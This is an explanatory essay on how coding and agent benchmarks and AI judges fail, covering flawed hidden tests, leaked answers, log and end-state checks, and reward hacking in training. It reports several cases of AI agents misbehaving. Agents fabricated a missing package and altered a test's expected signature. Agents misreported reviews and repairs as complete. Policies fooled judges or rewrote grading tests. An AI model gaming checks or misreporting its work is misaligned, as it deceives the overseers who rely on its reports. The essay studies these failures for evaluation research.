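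OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required implementation details that were not in the task description. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that were not part of the task. Another 5.1 percent had various other flaws.

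In one flawed problem, a user wanted a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs to include data types in them. The developers' fix contained a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a model that solved the problem with a function called anything else would fail. Another problem comes from a mathematics library, where a single change fixed three faults in one function. The task describes only one of the faults, but the tests check all three.

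Hidden tests of this kind contain facts that aren't useful. The name `get_annotation` is just what one developer happened to type, while an unstated rule about how a sorting program should handle empty lists may at least reflect what the customer wanted.

The 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model often fails are more likely to have unfair tests. Still, it represents 82 of the 500 problems. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. An audit of failures also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because even poor solutions pass them.

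### When the model remembers the answer

Memory can help a model pass an unfair test that is hard to pass by skill. One SWE-bench Verified problem comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a parameter of that name had been added around version 4.1, and decided to implement it. This was one of 31 problems GPT-5.2 solved that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

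To see how far such knowledge extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, with up to 15 turns per problem to try different approaches. All three could reproduce fixes or task text from memory. Given a fragment of a task description, GPT-5.2 produced the original fix, including a check on the password that the fragment did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of the task and the fix from only a problem's identifier.

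GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have given them away. OpenAI used another model to check for this and then reviewed the strongest cases by hand. A competent programmer might also have guessed some of the shorter fixes, though not the wording of a comment. The examples show that the answers had leaked, but not how much the leak raised scores, because a model may recite a fix when pressed for one and still solve the problem without using it when asked to write code.

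The leak and the unfair tests together made high scores particularly hard to interpret. A model that had solved all the fair problems could improve only by passing unfair tests, which was easier if it remembered the original fix. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### A replacement with the same faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, in which the Center for AI Safety announced that it would track models' scores on the benchmark.

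The day after OpenAI's announcement, a post entitled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task was to let people join a forum with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supplied an email address every time, so they never checked this case. In another project, the developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark used tests from before the correction. One test expects the program to reply that 3 is in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a correct program fails.

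OpenAI then published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The faults included tests that were too strict or too lenient, missing requirements and misleading instructions.

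By that time the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests account for some of this, but they were the main fault in only 4 percent of tasks according to the agents and 9 percent according to the engineers. Models presumably passed other broken tasks by guessing unstated requirements or reproducing the original fix.

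The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A hidden test cannot detect this, because a copied fix is a correct program. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that one of the team's own models passed the tests in 60 percent of all runs, and in 72 percent of those in which it had retrieved material containing the solution. The problem also occurs outside code. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that a model with web access had obtained a benchmark's answer key, and corrected the affected scores in the model's *System Card* (2026).

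Models can also help find bad tests. The Qwen Team built a judge that explores a project, reads the tests and decides whether they match the written task. Its F1 score against human labels was 78.7 percent, rising to 81.2 percent when the judge also saw the developers' fix, so this privileged information helped a little. The team found that problems its model never solved were much more likely to be defective. Removing defective tasks from the training data improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

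### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

Even a fair hidden test checks only what a program does, but a project's maintainers also have to read the code and change it later. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

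Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68 percent. METR therefore counted a 68 percent approval rate as a score of 100, so a model with a 34 percent rate scores 50. After this adjustment, models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

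Many of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. But others failed to fix the problem or broke something else, so their passing the hidden tests was a false positive. The models were at a disadvantage in the comparison because a human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise. METR expects better instructions would prevent many of the rejections, and the models are now more than a year old.

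METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that most of the problems o3 often failed were flawed. The discrepancy may be partly because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a working solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would accept a particular patch, and they could reject a working patch for its style. The maintainers' three projects also do not include the ones in OpenAI's published examples. With only 27 issues, the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19 percent.

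FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, tries to grade patches as a maintainer would. The maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The grader still runs hidden tests, but if a solution uses different names from the reference, a language model can adapt the tests to fit it. This should deal with cases like `get_annotation`, as long as the language model does not also change the tests so that a real fault passes. Other checks limit how much of the project a patch may change and require any new tests the agent writes to fail on the old code. A language model grades readability and design. A patch that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero.

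One task shows why tests of behaviour are not enough. The agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same either way, so testing the output could not reveal the problem. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer considered this serious enough to reject the patch.

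The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), puts more weight on requirements that the task does not state. If an issue describes a fault in one part of the program and the same fault exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. A careful programmer could find the second fault from the task and the surrounding code, but could not deduce that a function must be called `get_annotation`. This distinction helps reconcile FrontierCode's approach with OpenAI's view that testing for unrequested features is a flaw, though the two seem to conflict. Many requirements fall between these two examples, and for those FrontierCode relies on the maintainer's opinion.

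Another way to make hidden tests fair is to say in advance what they will check. Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, that asks the agent to speed up a program that compares graphs. The instructions describe the hidden checks, including the required speed of 5,000 times the original. This makes the test fairer, but it also leaves the agent little need to work out what the user wants.

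Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5 percent, when FrontierCode 2.0 was released in October 2026, so models still have a lot of room to improve on the tests. Each task took its author more than 40 hours, so the 150 tasks in the first version required over 6,000 hours of work by people who already knew the projects. Much of this time went into checking the answers. In 80 percent of the tasks in the new version, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had accepted, often because reviewers had found an unusual case that the original handled badly. In one project, an AI agent checking the tasks found a security hole in the accepted code.

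When Cognition launched the benchmark, it said it did not plan to release the tasks, to keep them out of training data. This protects the secret better than SWE-bench did, but it also prevents outsiders from doing the kind of audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

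## Judges that can inspect the environment and its logs

A hidden test runs a program and checks its output, but many agents cancel bookings, edit files and send messages instead of producing a program. A judge then has to establish whether the changes they report took place.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and refund the fare, and the agent replies that it has done both. A report judge reads only this reply, a log judge reads the execution log, and a database judge looks up the booking and the refund afterwards and compares them with the correct outcome. If the agent never called the cancellation tool, the log judge and the database judge can tell, but the report judge can't. If the agent refunded the right amount without checking that the fare was refundable, only the log shows the omission, because the database looks the same as it would after a proper refund.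 If the agent promised a voucher that the airline doesn't offer, the promise appears in the reply but not in the database.

Mohammadi (2026) measured much of this in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script dealt with every request correctly, and Mohammadi inserted a single fault into copies of its runs. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones, once from the request and reply alone and once from every step. The table shows the share of runs the model flagged. The last column, derived from the definitions of the faults, shows what a comparison with the correct end state would flag.

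| Type of run | Judge sees request and reply | Judge sees every step | End-state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, wrong procedure | 43% | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong amount refunded | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Stopped before acting | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| No fault | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The first two figures for the report judge don't show that it can detect incorrect runs, though they look respectable. In those runs the reply was identical to the reply in the correct run, and the judge flagged the correct version just as often, because some kinds of request made it more likely to flag any reply.

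The log judge did badly on invented promises, although it had enough information to see that nothing in the run supported them. Of the four such promises Mohammadi used, the judge flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged every correct run even with the full log. A log therefore helps only a judge that can read it. The wrong refunds were easier to catch than they would be in practice, because the scripted reply still named the correct amount, which contradicted the log. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 refund replies.

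A log records what each tool returned at the time, which may no longer be true when the run ends. This experiment did not cover that weakness. *Incident-Arena* (2026) includes a test in which an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Agents reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write that had succeeded before the fault returned. A judge reading those logs would have found a real, successful test, but the checks on the final state failed all 11 runs.

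### Comparing the end state with a goal

Several well-known benchmarks grade agents by the final state of the environment. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for customer service. Each task has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy that the agent must follow. A language model plays the customer, using written instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

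The task's writers also recorded the correct change to the database, which is to return the bottle and refund a particular credit card. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the agent's database with the one this change produces. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if the databases are identical and both numbers appear. It can otherwise word its messages in any way and look up any information.

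This works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't say which card to refund, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different card from run to run. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved.

The grader has two pieces of privileged information. The final database shows what happened, and the correct database is a reference answer written by people who knew what the customer wanted and what the policy allowed. Given both, a simple program can grade the agent without any knowledge of customer service.

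OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, uses the same approach for office tasks. Its scripts compare the agent's document or spreadsheet with a prepared "golden" file. WebArena has agents use working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. It checks page content for some tasks and the wording of the agent's answer for others.

Such comparisons often reject successful runs. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. The benchmarks' rules accepted only 56 percent of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one WebArena task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that answered in a full sentence failed. These errors can change rankings. According to the experts, GPT-4o completed 42 percent of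 the WebArena tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33 percent, but under the rules Qwen2.5-VL ranked higher, with 30 percent to GPT-4o's 26 percent.

The environment can also change after a benchmark is released. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one leading agent's measured score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

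### What an end-state check misses

In 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse, leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that a program that returns only empty replies passes all these tasks and so outscores an agent based on GPT-4o, which scores 35 percent. In another 2 percent of the airline tasks, the customer asks for information and the benchmark searches the reply for it, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. To tell a reasoned refusal from inaction, a judge needs the reply and the log, which shows whether the agent looked up the ticket rules.

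A check misses harmful side effects in anything it doesn't compare. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it would catch a second, unwanted cancellation. A script that compares only one spreadsheet with its golden file would pass an agent that had also deleted another file. Zhu and colleagues recommend also comparing things that should have stayed the same. Model judges are a poor substitute for this comparison. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to flag runs with possible side effects, experts agreed with only about 7 percent of its flags.

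An agent can also reach the right end state in the wrong way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after returning an item without the customer's confirmation, which the policy forbids. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that τ-bench offers extra checks on actions and messages but leaves them out of the main score for most tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) addresses the same gap in OSWorld by having judges assess each step against subgoals.

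Graders sometimes check the wrong evidence. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. One type of attack makes a database pause, and the grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. But the command could appear there without having run. According to Zhu and colleagues, this error inflated the measured success rate by about 33 percentage points.

### Agents that fabricate a missing package

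Agents that prepare software for use provide a particularly clear example of passing a check without doing the task. They install the packages a project depends on, and a passing test suite usually counts as proof that the installation works. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, built projects that needed a package the agent could not obtain, for example because it was on a company server the agent could not reach. The right response was to report the problem.

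The agents usually wrote a fake package with the same name instead, and the tests passed. In a simple test setup without safeguards, both Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 16 out of 16 runs. In another project, a secret key for verifying a signature was missing. The agent invented a key, created a package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

Matter also tried two existing systems for this kind of work, Repo2Run and SetupX, and both recorded most of the fabricated installations as successes. Repo2Run checks only that the test files load. SetupX is more thorough and uses one model to look for faults in the finished environment and another to investigate them. Access to the environment was evidently not enough to catch the fabrication reliably. Matter could identify it with certainty because he had built the projects and knew that no genuine installation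 could pass. An operator without that knowledge would have to check where each package came from.

Qwen still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs after Matter added an explicit rule against it to SetupX's instructions. In one run, it acknowledged the rule and then described the fake as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." In the simple setup, a tool for reporting problems made no difference by itself. Both models stopped fabricating when Matter combined a direct prohibition with the reporting tool and ended the run as soon as the agent used the tool. Repo2Run also needed new instructions that put less emphasis on passing the tests.

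### Checking actions against a prepared list

Checking the agent's actions as well as their result closes some of these gaps. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, messaging and a calendar. For each task, human annotators prepare a minimal list of the actions that should change something and record which depend on others. Actions that only read information don't count, so the agent can explore freely.

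The verifier first counts how often the agent used each tool that changes something. If the list of correct actions contains two messages and the agent sent three, the run fails. The verifier then goes through the correct actions in dependency order and looks for a matching action by the agent. For a reply to an email, the identifier of the original email must match exactly, but the wording can vary. A language model is given the user's request and both versions of the text, and judges whether the two versions are equivalent. The verifier also checks that the agent had already completed every action this one depends on. If the task specifies a time, the agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The run passes only if every correct action has a match.

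This is stricter than comparing end states. An agent that puts an appointment in the wrong place and then corrects it will fail, even though the calendar ends up right. Froger and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the first mistake may matter for safety. They also found that lists of actions were easier for people to write and read than lists of differences between two states. The drawback is that the verifier accepts only one set of changes as correct, so an agent that sends the right message through the wrong messaging app also fails.

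Froger and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the correct lists in ways they knew would either preserve or spoil the solution, and checking that the verdict changed only when it should. This test is quick but covers only errors that someone has thought of, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared the verifier with a language model that received the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt.

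| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Verifier using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Verifier using Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B in a single prompt | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision and recall here refer to the runs that a judge accepts as successful. The figures imply that Llama with a single prompt accepted about a third of the failed runs, while the verifier using the same model accepted fewer than one in a hundred. So the improvement came from how the verifier used the information, with ordinary code doing the exact comparisons and the model answering only narrow questions about wording. Replacing Llama with Gemini or Claude didn't help, perhaps because Froger and colleagues had tuned the prompts for Llama.

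The model-based part of the verifier failed when Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a source of reward in training. An agent learned to overload the model with complicated text so that it accepted messages with no useful answer. This happened on search tasks, where the final message is the only action to check and the exact comparisons offer little protection. In later experiments, adding the same check on message style to every task stopped this behavior.

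### How well model judges assess agent runs

Most tasks have no prepared list of actions, so developers often ask a language model to judge the run as a whole. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges on their web runs, and at least 30 percent of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The judges were 2024 and early 2025 models. Some of the disagreement reflects unclear cases, since two human annotators agreed on success only 89 percent of the time.

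Lù and colleagues also varied what GPT-4o mini saw of the final web page. It always had the agent's actions and stated reasoning.

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 74% |
| Screenshot | 65% | 78% |
| Text description of the page's structure | 62% | 86% |
| Both | 62% | 82% |

Seeing the page helped the judge recognise successes but barely reduced the share of accepted runs that had failed. One reason is that judges tended to believe the agent. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the judge reported a purchase. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Be Monitored* that a model's written reasoning can help a judge detect misconduct, but training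 against such a judge can teach the model to hide it.

A judge may do better if it can investigate for itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays the actions from 333 agent runs involving files, databases and office programs to restore each run's final state, which the judge can then query. It also gives judges web tools for checking the results of online searches. Across all the tasks, judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on F1 than judges that only read the run, but still averaged only 0.72.

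Part of the problem is that a judge has to decide what to look up. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to analyse a company's employee records but invented 12 and analysed those. A judge with access to the database made 30 tool calls, found about 240,000 real current records, and concluded that the agent had not done the work. Given a biasing cue, the same judge stopped after 11 calls. It had counted the 12 invented records but never queried the real tables, although it had seen them listed.

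### When there is no goal state

A company that uses an agent to serve real customers has the logs and can query its own database, but nobody has written down the correct outcome of each conversation.

A judge can catch many false reports just by checking them against the environment or its logs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents asked to review a set of files left at least one required file unread in 68 percent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 percent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. A short program could find the unread files by comparing the list of required files with the files opened in the log. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users had described, agents misreported their own actions in 10.3 percent of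 the failures and the state of the environment in 3.2 percent.

Other false reports are consistent with the log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. Each step had worked, but the agent had uploaded the code to a different branch than the one the user had asked about. To catch this, a judge has to know which branch the user meant and check it.

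Companies can also write rules about procedure that apply to every conversation, such as checking eligibility before paying a refund. Mohammadi's rule checker caught all faults of four of the six types and flagged no correct runs. Another rule, which required a fixed sequence of tools, caught a fifth type. But when Mohammadi applied that rule to a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed, because the agent didn't always work in the same order, as the script in the earlier test had.

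For everything else, the company needs a judge that can work out what the agent should have done. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) tested judges under similar conditions, on τ-bench's retail tasks and on data analysis. At each step, the judge saw only what the agent had seen up to that point. Human annotators, who could see the whole run, agreed with about 88 percent of the error locations the best judge reported, but accepted its explanations only about 65 percent of the time. They reviewed only errors that judges had reported, so the study doesn't show how many the judges missed.

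False alarms also matter more in deployment, because most runs are fine. Mohammadi's log judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but the sample is so small that the judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. If 5 percent of real runs contained a fault, as few as 55 percent of its alarms might be genuine. For the report judge, the share of genuine alarms would be 9 percent.

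The hardest errors to catch are those in which the agent misunderstood the customer. If it cancelled the outbound flight when the customer meant the return, the reply, the log and the database all show the same cancellation. Asking the customer to confirm the change beforehand can supply part of the missing goal state, because the log then records what the customer agreed to and a program can compare that with the database. The log still doesn't show whether the airline's policy allowed the change, so a person or model that understands the policy has to check.

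## Training a model against a judge that holds the answer

Although the Gaia2 verifier had a prepared list of correct actions, an agent in training learned to write messages that the verifier wrongly accepted. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs doesn't protect against this, because an agent in training keeps writing new outputs and repeats whatever earns a reward.

### How a rare error grows

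Suppose a policy answers a certain problem correctly 30 percent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 0.1 percent of the time, and the judge accepts both. In the simplest model of training, each round multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor and reduces the probability of the rest, so the right answer stays 300 times as common as the wrong one. Once the rejected answers have disappeared, the policy is right 99.7 percent of the time and gives the accepted wrong answer 0.3 percent of the time, about three times as often as before. On a harder problem, where the right answer starts at 0.1 percent and the accepted wrong answer at 1 percent, the same training leaves the policy wrong 91 percent of the time.

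*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this idealised kind of training as a filter, because it removes rejected answers without changing the relative proportions of the accepted ones. Real training differs because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so a policy can learn a habit on one problem and use it on all the others.

Suppose some habit makes the judge accept any answer, and the policy uses it in one output in 1,000. Otherwise the policy works honestly and is right 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that each training round multiplies a behaviour's weight by one plus its average reward, where an accepted answer earns 1. The habit's weight then doubles each round while the weight of honest work grows 1.6 times, so the odds of the habit grow by a factor of 2/1.6 = 1.25. After 31 rounds, about half the outputs use it. The habit spreads because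 it earns the reward every time, even though that reward is no larger than the one for a right answer.

The table shows how many rounds the habit needs to reach half of all outputs.

| Accuracy of honest work | Judge always accepts the habit | Judge accepts it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 48 |
| 60% | 31 | Never |
| 90% | 135 | Never |

Honest work usually improves during training, which slows the spread of the habit, so the result depends partly on which of the two grows faster. Testing the judge before training may not reveal the problem. If a developer checks the judge on 500 of the policy's early outputs, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them contains the habit.

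### Learning the answers or exploiting the comparison

A policy can exploit a judge that has the answer key in two ways. First, it may learn the hidden answers from its rewards. If a question has four options, eight random guesses will include the right letter 90 percent of the time, and the reward identifies it. After several passes over the same questions, the policy could learn to output the right letters without learning the subject, much as random submissions can reveal a leaderboard's labels. Second, the policy may find outputs that the judge wrongly accepts as matching the answers, without learning the answers themselves.

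In most of the reported collapses, the policy exploited the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and tabulates 16 training experiments in which the judge had a reference answer or tests. Training collapsed under at least one condition in eight of these experiments. In four of the eight, the policy found something that the judge wrongly accepted, and in two it rewrote the tests or the grading program. In the other two, the researchers had added random errors to the rewards. Gupta and Joshi attribute none of the eight collapses to the policy having learned the answers.

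However, a policy that had learned the answers would not appear to collapse. Its reward would rise, and so would its accuracy on any test that used the same questions. Contamination shows how misleading such gains can be. When given the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems from memory, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 percent. In another study, training the same Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on a newer competition. Researchers disagree about how random rewards could help, but memorised answers are one of the main explanations.

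### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with several judges, all of which had the reference answers. The simplest judge was a rule-based checker. It was almost always right when it accepted an answer, but such checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, often because they were in an unexpected form. The checkers rejected more correct answers when a stronger model had written them.

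The researchers therefore had a language model recheck each answer the rules rejected. They tried an ordinary reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same model fine-tuned for grading. The table shows how well each model graded those answers, and the policy's best average score on six mathematics tests.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Policy's best score | Did the policy exploit it? |
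|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then untuned model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | Yes |

The tuned model produced a worse policy even though it was the better grader. After about 450 steps, the tuned judge's rewards rose sharply, but GPT-4o's grading of samples against the reference answers showed that the policy was getting worse. The policy had learned to give very short or meaningless replies that the judge accepted. The score of 55.6 comes from the best point in the run, before the collapse.

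To test the judges' vulnerability, Huang and colleagues then gave them 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had raised the acceptance rate for one kind from 22 to 35 percent. But the untuned model also accepted many worthless answers, including 24 percent of another kind. The policy never exploited this, perhaps because it was too weak to find outputs that would fool the judge. A stronger policy might have found them, so the lack of exploitation is only weak evidence that the untuned judge is safe.

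A judge can be both more accurate and harder to exploit. A third model, xVerify, had higher precision (0.90) and recall (0.78) than either of the others, and it accepted at most about 1 percent of the six main kinds of worthless answer. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They think it is more robust because it gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, so an answer has less opportunity to influence it. If so, developers face a trade-off, because Lee and colleagues found that some reasoning judges followed an answer key more closely.

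### Random errors and consistent errors

Random errors do surprisingly little harm. Let a be the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. On average, a wrong answer earns a reward of a and a right answer earns 1 − b. The usual training methods compare each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so what matters is the difference between the two rewards:

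J = 1 − a − b.

If J is positive, the policy should learn in the right direction, but more slowly than it would with a perfect judge. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. The judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* has a J of 0.82. If its errors were random, training against it would take about a fifth longer than training against a perfect judge.

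In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent on MATH-500, compared with 76 percent when every reward was correct. The formula does not fully explain the results, because Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent. False positives also tend to do more harm than false negatives at the same J.

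A consistent error can do far more damage. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a rule-based checker that compared answers to arithmetic tasks with the correct ones. Training with the unaltered checker produced 85.6 percent accuracy. When the checker also accepted any output containing a certain word, the model learned to use the word and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent. When a stock opening phrase triggered the error instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time its trigger appeared.

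These results fit the calculation above, in which a habit that works half the time disappears if honest work succeeds more often than that. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how much more reward the trigger earned than other outputs, multiplied by how often the policy produced it at the start. Neither factor depends on whether the judge has the right answers, and in these experiments the judge had all of them.

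### Experiments in which the truth is known

To find out which errors do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of every output. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a program can calculate it. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, has to explain a decision by citing those features, and it scores highly if it cites the relevant ones and few others.

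Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy for 150 steps with an exact judge and with various flawed ones. Its true score was 0.73 before training. Where the table has two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Judge | Chance of preferring the worse of two explanations | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 2–4% | 0.88, 0.84 |
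| Confuses some similar features | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

The judge that ignored irrelevant features checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes. The policy went from citing five or six features on average to seven or eight in one run and eight or nine in the other. In the first run, the judge's score on new cases was 0.94, while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

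That judge had the complete and correct access rules. The judge with a rule missing still ranked explanations almost correctly and did no measurable harm. In this experiment, how the judge used its privileged information mattered more than whether the information was complete. The judge that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every attempt stated the decision correctly and got full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

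The judge that misread features at random did about as much damage as the overgenerous judge, although the paper's title suggests that overgenerous judges are the main danger. The random judge's own scores also fell, which would have alerted a developer, whereas the overgenerous judge gave near-perfect scores.

The damage was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models. The judge that ignored irrelevant features did some harm in all ten new runs, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with about 0.2 in the original runs. Five attempts to explain the discrepancy failed, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

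### Errors that many problems share

Li and colleagues examined another property of a judge's errors, the number of problems on which it accepts the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model (about 100,000 parameters) on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the judge accepted the right product and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for several or all of them. The judge's error rate was the same in every run.

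Before training, 12.8 percent of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, the share rose to an average of 16 percent, although the ten runs varied widely. With training steps three times as large, it rose by 60 percentage points when the wrong answer was shared, but still fell when each problem had its own.

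This happens because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem. If the judge accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, the policy also tries that answer on others, where the judge rejects it, and those rejections make it less likely on every problem. If the judge accepts the answer everywhere, there are no rejections to make it less likely. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed this effect.

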